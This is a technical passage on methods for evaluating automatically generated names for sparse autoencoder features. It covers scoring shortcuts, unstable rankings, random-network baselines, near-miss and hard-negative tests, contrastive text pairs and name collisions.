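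Measuring precision takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to read many passages to find enough that it judges to fit the name. For "politics", it would have to read about 1,000 random passages to find 40. Gao and colleagues avoided this with Neuron to Graph, a method that describes a feature as a set of word patterns with gaps. A program can check these patterns against a large amount of text without a language model. For one feature, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were accurate but too narrow. Word patterns can describe "don't stop" but not sarcasm, so the method works mainly for low-level features.

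Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show how the choice of measure affects which name scores best. They consider a neuron that fires only on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The name "animal" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, while "dog" has a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1. A third measure, intersection over union, divides the number of pictures that both match the name and fire the neuron by the number that do at least one. It gives 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 for "pet", the correct name.

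They then tested 18 measures by removing half of the correct labels in one test and adding wrong labels in another. A reliable measure's score should fall in both tests. Only five did: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and two measures that combine precision and recall (F1 and AUPRC). AUC, the chance that a random firing example ranks above a random non-firing one, failed. For yes-or-no predictions, AUC equals balanced accuracy. But correlation failed when the test mixed the strongest examples with random ones, which is how researchers usually choose passages for simulation.

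### A rule that counts marks

Broad names can score well on weak tests, and so can a rule that uses no name at all. In December 2026, Chen looked at the fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of a GPT-2 SAE. Each test run has 20 passages in which the feature fires and five others. In each firing passage, the software marks every token on which the feature reaches at least 30% of its maximum strength in that passage. In the others, it marks a fixed number of random tokens. It bases that number on all the tokens in the firing passages on which the feature fires, however weakly, so the other passages have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

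Chen's rule accepts a passage if its number of marks differs from this fixed number. The rule uses neither the feature's name nor the passage's text. Over 1,001 stored runs, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the names and passages reached 0.838. For one feature, every firing passage had one mark and every other passage had two, so the rule got all 25 passages right.

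The 0.969 depends on marks that Chen rebuilt, because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. Chen used a version of the code that also reproduces the stored order of the passages. The score also depends on giving the rule the fixed number in advance. A rule that infers the number from the unlabelled marks in a run scored 0.902 on 500 new GPT-2 features, still above the scorers' 0.844. On the 27 runs available for Gemma-2-2B, the difference between that rule and the scorers was too uncertain to show which did better.

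Chen found similar clues elsewhere. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software always marks the same position in passages where the feature doesn't fire, and a rule that checks this position scored 0.978. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages usually have the strongest token in the middle, so predicting that the feature fires only on the middle token gives a simulation score of 0.732. Detection has no marks to count, which is another reason to prefer it for a broad feature.

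The scorers didn't necessarily use a clue just because it was in the data. When Chen marked the other passages in the same pattern as the firing ones, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499. But the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two original scorers, fell by only 0.001, so it had apparently not been counting marks. The other, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept a firing passage if the passage's middle token had no mark. It may have relied on the mark's position, or such passages may be harder to judge.

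Chen proposes that researchers report every score next to the best score of any rule that ignores the name. Let $B$ be that best score on the same passages. A score counts as evidence about a name only if

$$\text{score with the real name}>B\quad\text{and}\quad\text{score with another feature's name}\le B.$$

The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition, since 0.838 is less than 0.969. The level of the score is therefore no evidence that the names are right, though they could still be right. Chen also recommends cutting passages at random positions, marking both kinds of passage the same way, and reporting how much of a simulation score comes from predictions within passages.

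Published rankings may still be sound, because a clue that raises every feature's score by a similar amount leaves their order unchanged. Chen compared Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages and on new passages without the position clue. The rank correlation was 0.73, and Chen's analysis, fixed in advance, did not show that the clue had changed the ranking. Removing the marking clue also hardly changed the gap between two SAEs in one published comparison. However, the ranking analysis is not very sensitive. When Chen planted an artificial clue in the passages for half of the features, the analysis failed to detect the harm in all 200 attempts. These results therefore neither refute nor confirm rankings based on the scores.

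### Pipeline settings and SAE designs

In July 2026, van der Ben and colleagues raised a different doubt about rankings. They compared three SAE designs while varying four settings: the corpus, the draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the name. They estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. In Pythia-160M, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the SAE design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection in Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%. For every measure in both models, the four settings together mattered more than the design.

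That comparison favors the settings because it sets four sources of variation combined against one. The corpora also included computer code, which is an extreme change for many features. But in the two examples above, a single setting mattered much more than the design. The order of the designs also changed. The largest difference between two designs on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the same two designs were practically equal on fuzzing. Anthropic researchers had warned in 2024 that their own tests probably couldn't detect small differences between newer SAE designs.

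Rankings of individual features were even less stable. Two random top tens drawn from 250 features would share 0.4 features on average. When van der Ben and colleagues changed only the draw of examples, the top tens for simulation and detection overlapped about as much as random lists, or less, so anyone who picks the ten "best explained" features from one run should expect a different ten from a run with new examples. Rewording the names left most of the top ten for detection in place, and in Apertus the overlap was more than forty times the level of chance.

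Fuzzing was sensitive even to wording. When the explainer's names were paraphrased without changing their meaning, the intraclass correlation for fuzzing was only 0.24 in Pythia and 0.27 in Apertus, far below the values for detection. This also favours detection, because a broad name can be worded in many ways.

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest repeating the scoring with several draws of examples to check for instability. They advise caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or if the top lists overlap less than twice as much as they would by chance. A name with a repeatable score may still be wrong. For example, "election campaigns" could score 0.99 on every draw from the constructed feature's strongest passages. The study used one scorer and one layer per model, so other combinations may be more or less stable.

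### Random networks with well-named features

Another way to test a score is to apply it where there should be little to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, so the models could no longer predict text. They trained SAEs on these models' activations and had Llama 3.1 70B name and score 100 features from each. In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the fuzzing scores were close to those for the trained models. The scores fell to about chance in a control that kept the trained model's weights but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared.

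One explanation, suggested by that last result, is that even a random network passes along the identity of each input word. An SAE can then find a feature for the word "stop", and an explainer can name it correctly. The name deserves its high score, but the feature reflects the input rather than anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how many different tokens each feature fires on, and found a difference between trained and random models that the scores had missed. (Feature nonlocality applies the same formula to the tokens that influence a feature.) Features in trained models fired on a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while those in random models fired on only one or a few tokens at every layer. An average score can therefore be high because an SAE has many simple features that are easy to name, so it is weak evidence of how well the procedure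 names broad ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In the version that did best, each feature's direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point throughout training. GPT-4o mini named 200 features from each SAE and scored each name on 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 random ones. The restricted SAE's names scored about 0.87 and the ordinary SAE's 0.90. Some of the restricted SAE's features had fairly broad names, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

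Even with this restriction, training could move each feature a long way towards something useful. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A direction at exactly 0.8 can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, where the vectors have 2,304 dimensions, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The test also measures only when a feature fires, which is determined by the encoder, and training could set the encoder freely.

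A stricter version fixed the encoder's directions at random and let training adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so the score does fall when the firing pattern is mostly random. It is still a little unsettling that this many features got reasonable names. Korznikov and colleagues, like Heap and colleagues, present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

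### What a high score still shows

A name can describe a feature correctly even if the feature is trivial or the SAE is poor. To test whether scores can show that a name is correct, Chen built new test passages for 49 GPT-2 features, cutting the text at random positions so that a token's position gave no clue about whether the feature fired. Jev's average simulation score was 0.331 with the real names and 0.013 with names from other features, and the real name scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real names and 0.019 with the others. The names therefore contained information about when the features fire, and the scorers used it.

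Swapping names in this way takes little extra effort in any test, but several names for one feature can pass. The constructed feature's detection score would be about 0.5 with a name from an unrelated feature, and both "election campaigns" (0.69) and "politics" (0.975) would score clearly higher.

Comparing two names for the same feature on the same passages is more informative. Neither name can score higher just because its corpus or sample of examples was easier, and it doesn't matter how well random networks score. Within balanced accuracy, the share of firing passages that a name accepts deserves more trust than the share of non-firing passages it rejects. If "politics" accepts 98% of firing passages from the full range, that is good evidence that it covers the strikes, petitions and lobbying that "election campaigns" leaves out. The 97% of non-firing passages it rejects are mostly recipes,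 football reports and software manuals, which almost any political name would reject.

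## Testing a name against near misses and similar features

To find out whether "politics" is too broad a name for the constructed feature, a researcher needs near misses, which are passages that resemble the feature's examples but don't make it fire. Here, those are political texts in which nobody acts, such as an opinion poll or a minister's biography. If 3,000 of the 99,000 non-firing passages in the corpus are texts of this kind, a random sample of 100 non-firing passages will contain only about three of them.

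### Political texts in which nobody acts

On a random sample like that, the scorer wrongly accepts only about two more passages with the name "politics" than with a better name, "people taking collective political action". If every non-firing passage in the test is a near miss, the difference is easy to see.

| Name | Firing passages accepted | Random others rejected | Balanced accuracy | Near misses rejected | Balanced accuracy |
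|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Politics" | 98% | 97% | 0.975 | 20% | 0.59 |
| "People taking collective political action" | 95% | 99% | 0.97 | 85% | 0.90 |

Even with the longer name, the scorer may accept a report about a march that the organisers called off, and the word "collective" may lead it to reject one about a lone candidate knocking on doors.

A test still needs some random passages to catch names that are too broad. The name "people doing things together" might reject most of these near misses, since nobody in them does anything, but it would accept every passage about a football match.

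Real names can also be far too broad. Neuronpedia described one feature in terms of web development instructions, but *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that texts written from that description didn't activate the feature at all. The feature responds to a single programming language, Dart, and to related terms such as "package:flutter". Neuronpedia described another feature as firing on third-person singular verbs, but it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* treats this description as a hallucination, but "hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the description may just be much too broad. *SAEExplainer* promotes a rival way of writing names, so its two examples don't show how common the problem is.

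Writing new texts from a name exposed both mistakes, but it won't always work. EleutherAI pointed out that a model given the name "stop" for the "don't stop" feature might happen to write only "don't stop", and the wrong name would pass the test. It is safer to look for near misses on purpose.

### Texts with a similar meaning

One way to find near misses is to search a corpus for sentences that are similar to a feature's examples but don't activate it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) do this in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They find that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and that these near misses expose biases in existing methods.

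They also build each explanation from separate components and refine it over several rounds. This format suits near misses, because each near miss can test a single component. For the constructed feature, the components might be "a political subject" and "people acting on it". An opinion poll has only the first, and neighbours clearing snow together have only something like the second.

The search results depend on the examples it starts from. If all the examples are about election campaigns, the nearest non-firing passages will be about polls and electoral law, and will probably not include a dispute at a port. It also helps to read some of the results before counting them against a name. If the constructed feature failed to fire on a passage about a boycott only because its activation fell just short of a TopK cutoff, the passage would look like a near miss, and a correct name would lose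 points for accepting it.

### Texts that fire a similar feature

Near misses can also come from other features in the same SAE. EleutherAI took the ten features whose decoder directions were closest to a given feature's and used their strongest examples as the non-firing passages in a detection test. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance, and rose again with more distant neighbours.

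That fall is probably too large, because similar features often fire on the same text and EleutherAI didn't remove the shared passages. If 30% of the supposed negatives activate the feature, a judge using a perfect name will accept them, and the name will score only $(1+0.7)/2=0.85$. The result did show that the names worked less well on similar contexts, but not how much less.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this mistake by using only texts where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. For each of eight models, they sampled 100 active features at random from an SAE. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the names and Mistral Small scored them, and then the two swapped roles. The scores are AUCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

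| Model | Qwen explains, random negatives | Qwen explains, hard negatives | Mistral explains, random negatives | Mistral explains, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average of all eight | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

On average, the names lost between 30% and 40% of their advantage over guessing. The features of Gemma-2-9B seem clearly better explained than those of GPT-2 when tested with random negatives, but the two are practically equal with hard negatives. Perhaps the names of the larger model's features identify the right subject but not the part of it that each feature responds to.

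The choice of negatives can also decide whether a new kind of SAE looks like an improvement. Massive activations are a few extremely large values that make one direction account for most of the variation in a model's activations. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with that direction removed and compared the names of the 100 features that mattered most to the model's predictions. For GPT-2, with Mistral as the explainer, the score rose from 0.665 to 0.715 against random negatives but fell from 0.629 to 0.619 against hard ones. With Qwen as the explainer, it rose in both tests, from 0.470 to 0.727 against random negatives and from 0.411 to 0.633 against hard ones.

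The texts had at most 33 tokens and the study didn't separate broad features from narrow ones, so we can't tell from these figures which kind is affected more. Another problem is that features with similar decoder directions don't always fire on similar inputs, because the encoder determines when a feature fires.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found two features of Pythia-160M whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. One fires on "the", the other on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Adding either direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely in most of the prompts tested. Zhang and Wang use the term "feature sharding" for cases where several features write nearly the same thing to the activations but fire in different contexts.

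"Whose" is a rather easy negative for naming a feature that fires on "the". Among feature pairs with similar decoders, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions. Choosing neighbours by how often they fire on the same texts avoids this problem. However, a feature for strikes may then be hard to use as a neighbour of the constructed feature, because the constructed feature may also fire on every text where the strikes feature fires.

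### Pairs that differ in one property

A corpus may not contain the near miss needed to settle a question, so researchers sometimes write their own. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" to find the features that help a small model choose between "is" and "are". The two texts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so a feature whose activation changes between them is related to that difference. The feature might still respond only to the final "s", which a pair like "child" and "children" would test.

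Names that involve tone take more work to test. Suppose a feature fires on text in which angry customers complain about their bills. Possible names include "anger", "complaints about bills" and "angry complaints". Varying the tone and the subject independently gives four texts.

| Subject | Angry | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| A billing error | "You charged me twice. Fix it now." | "I think you charged me twice. Could you check?" |
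| Opening hours | "Do you people ever open?" | "Could you tell me when you open?" |

A feature for anger should fire on both texts in the angry column, and a feature for billing complaints on both texts in the first row. A feature for angry complaints should fire only on the first text. The angry question about opening hours is close to a complaint, so a careful researcher would try another subject as well.

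The angry texts are also blunter than the polite ones, so the feature may be responding to bluntness. A long, formal sentence can be just as angry: "I am appalled that you have charged me twice, and I expect you to correct this immediately." If the feature fires on that too, bluntness isn't the trigger. One pair of texts is rarely enough, because it is nearly impossible to change a text's tone without changing something else.

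Testing the constructed feature requires a pair of sentences with the same people and political subject, such as "The dockworkers marched against the new port law" and "The dockworkers read about the new port law". Both fit "politics", but only the first fits "people taking collective political action". A language model can write many such pairs, much as one wrote counterexamples for Ma and colleagues' study of reasoning features.

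The same approach can test a low-level name against a high-level one. When Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to describe features, the researchers commonly wrote something like "text about politics" and missed grammatical patterns, such as the feature firing on plural nouns. Testing the feature on a recipe full of plural nouns and a political sentence with none would show which name fits better.

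Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On a balanced set that also included male nurses and female professors, the classifier identified the profession correctly 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned gender. Someone who named a feature using only the original biographies could likewise call it "nursing" when it responds to women.

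The researchers read the examples for each of the 67 features that the classifier relied on, along with the words each feature promoted, and switched off the 55 features that seemed irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Their descriptions were good enough for sorting features into relevant and irrelevant, a task that did not require telling one gender feature from another.

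### One name for 101 features

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) stud.ies how often different features share a name. It uses 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that the *Sparse Feature Circuits* project had named by hand. These features have only 235 different names, and 82.1% of the features share a name with at least one other. The name "plural nouns" covers 101 features at 18 places in the two models.

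McCann measures how much a name reveals about which feature it belongs to. If $N$ features have names, and $n_a$ of them share the name $a$, the information in a name is

$$I=\log_2 N-\sum_a\frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a.$$

Identifying one of eight features takes $\log_2 8=3$ bits. If four of the features share one name, two share another, and two have names of their own, the average uncertainty left after reading a name is $\frac48\cdot2+\frac28\cdot1=1.25$ bits, so the name supplies 1.75 of the 3 bits. In McCann's data, identifying a feature takes about 9.5 bits, and the name supplies 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. The name "plural nouns" accounts for about a third of the missing bits.

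A detection test can't reveal the overlap. Two features with the same name that fire on the same test passages get the same score, however well the name tells them apart. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would mean the name predicts one feature well, but it might predict many of the other 100 just as well.

The overlap looks larger than it would in a random sample because of how Marks and colleagues collected these features. They were studying how models match verbs to singular and plural subjects, and how a classifier uses profession and gender, so they were looking for features that distinguish singular from plural. Of the 15 most common names, 13 concern singular or plural, and these cover 307 features, or 43% of the total. The other two are "she" and "he". According to the project's code page for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the names were mainly used to label diagrams. "Plural nouns"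 is adequate for that purpose.

McCann also counts features as sharing a name when they are in different layers or even different models. A researcher would normally know which layer a feature came from, which makes the problem much smaller, because the 101 "plural nouns" features average between five and six at each place. But McCann compares exact wording, so "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different names. Counting by meaning would increase the overlap.

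McCann expects automatic names to overlap at least as much, but hasn't measured this. They could overlap more or less than the hand-written names, which average only three words. Explainers often write whole phrases, which are less likely to match exactly but may still mean the same thing.

Even allowing for the selection, "plural nouns" shows that a name can be easy to give and check without identifying a particular feature. All 101 uses of the name may be correct, but if a researcher reports that a "plural nouns" feature changed the model's verb, a reader can't tell from the name which feature it was. A serial number would identify the feature, but neither the number nor the name would explain why the model has so many.

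The annotators had noticed some of the differences. Their optional notes on these features mention algebra, scientific text and several languages. Of the 70 features with notes, 39 had a qualification such as "mostly" or "except" in their notes. Moving such details into the name would make it a few words longer and might separate many of the features.

### The discrimination score

McCann proposes two remedies. The one that is easier to compute divides a feature's detection score by the number of features that share its name. The score of a "plural nouns" feature would drop from 0.95 to about 0.009. This remedy is easy to evade, since changing that feature's name to "nouns in the plural" would restore its full score.

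The other remedy is the discrimination score, which tests whether a name separates texts that fire one feature from texts that fire a similar one. For a feature $f$, McCann selects the $k$ features that most often fire on the same texts. For each of these neighbours $g$, the test uses pairs of texts: $t^+$ fires $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ fires $g$ but not $f$. A judge model $J$ reads the name $E$ and estimates how likely each text is to fire $f$. The score is

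$$S=\frac1k\sum_g \Pr\big[J(t^+,E)>J(t^-,E)\big].$$

Suppose the constructed feature has two neighbours, one for parliaments and one for disputes at work, and the test uses four pairs for each. A pair for the parliament neighbour might contain a petition against a bypass and an explanation of how a bill becomes law. Both are political, so the name "politics" helps the judge little, and the judge ranks two of the four pairs correctly. A pair for the workplace neighbour might contain a candidate's visit to a housing estate and an accountant's quarrel over overtime. Only the visit is political, so the judge ranks all four pairs correctly. The score is $(0.5+1)/2=0.75$.

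With "people taking collective political action", the judge ranks all four parliament pairs correctly. It gets one of the workplace pairs wrong, perhaps because a group of colleagues demanding better pay seems more collective than a lone candidate. The score is $(1+0.75)/2=0.875$. The comparison also shows which neighbours each name fails against, which is more useful than the average for revising a name.

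McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, which makes 32 pairs per feature, but has not yet run the test on real features. The formula counts a tie as a failure, so a judge that often gives both texts the same rating would push the score below 0.5 even for a reasonable name. If one feature's firings lie entirely within another's, one half of the pair doesn't exist. This would exclude a feature for strikes as a neighbour of the constructed feature, although a good name should capture the difference between the two.

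A low score can also result from a flaw in the SAE. Zhang and Wang argue that SAE features should be atomic interpretable units, with one feature for each concept and one concept for each feature. If an SAE has instead split one concept among several features according to incidental context, an accurate short name will fit all of them. Longer names could distinguish the features, but the added detail might describe accidents of the SAE's training more than anything the model uses.

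### Names that get the strength wrong

A feature can have a strength above zero on a near miss. Suppose the constructed feature has a strength of 9 on a passage about canvassing, 6 on one about a strike and 0 on a recipe. The names "political action, especially election campaigns" and "political action, especially strikes" lead to the same yes-or-no predictions for all three passages, but only the first puts them in the right order of strength.

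Zhang and Wang based a test on this difference. A judge reads a name and three passages, one each from the feature's low, middle and high range, then ranks the passages by expected strength. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. In a trial with 80 artificial features, they compared each correct name with one that swapped the middle and high cases. The correct name scored higher for all 80 features with ranking, for 67 when the judge predicted strength in fixed steps, as in simulation, and for at most 22 with yes-or-no scoring.

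Yes-or-no scoring was bound to do badly in the trial, because the swapped names were correct about whether each feature fired. The trial shows a blind spot in that scoring, but not how often real names have this fault. Across more than 600 real SAEs, judges ranked all three passages correctly a little over 60% of the time. Features that made up the largest share of a model's SAE activations did slightly worse than the rest (61.8% compared with 64.1%). Each trio includes a weaker case that may still share the feature's subject, so a name like "politics" can't succeed just by ruling out a passage about recipes.
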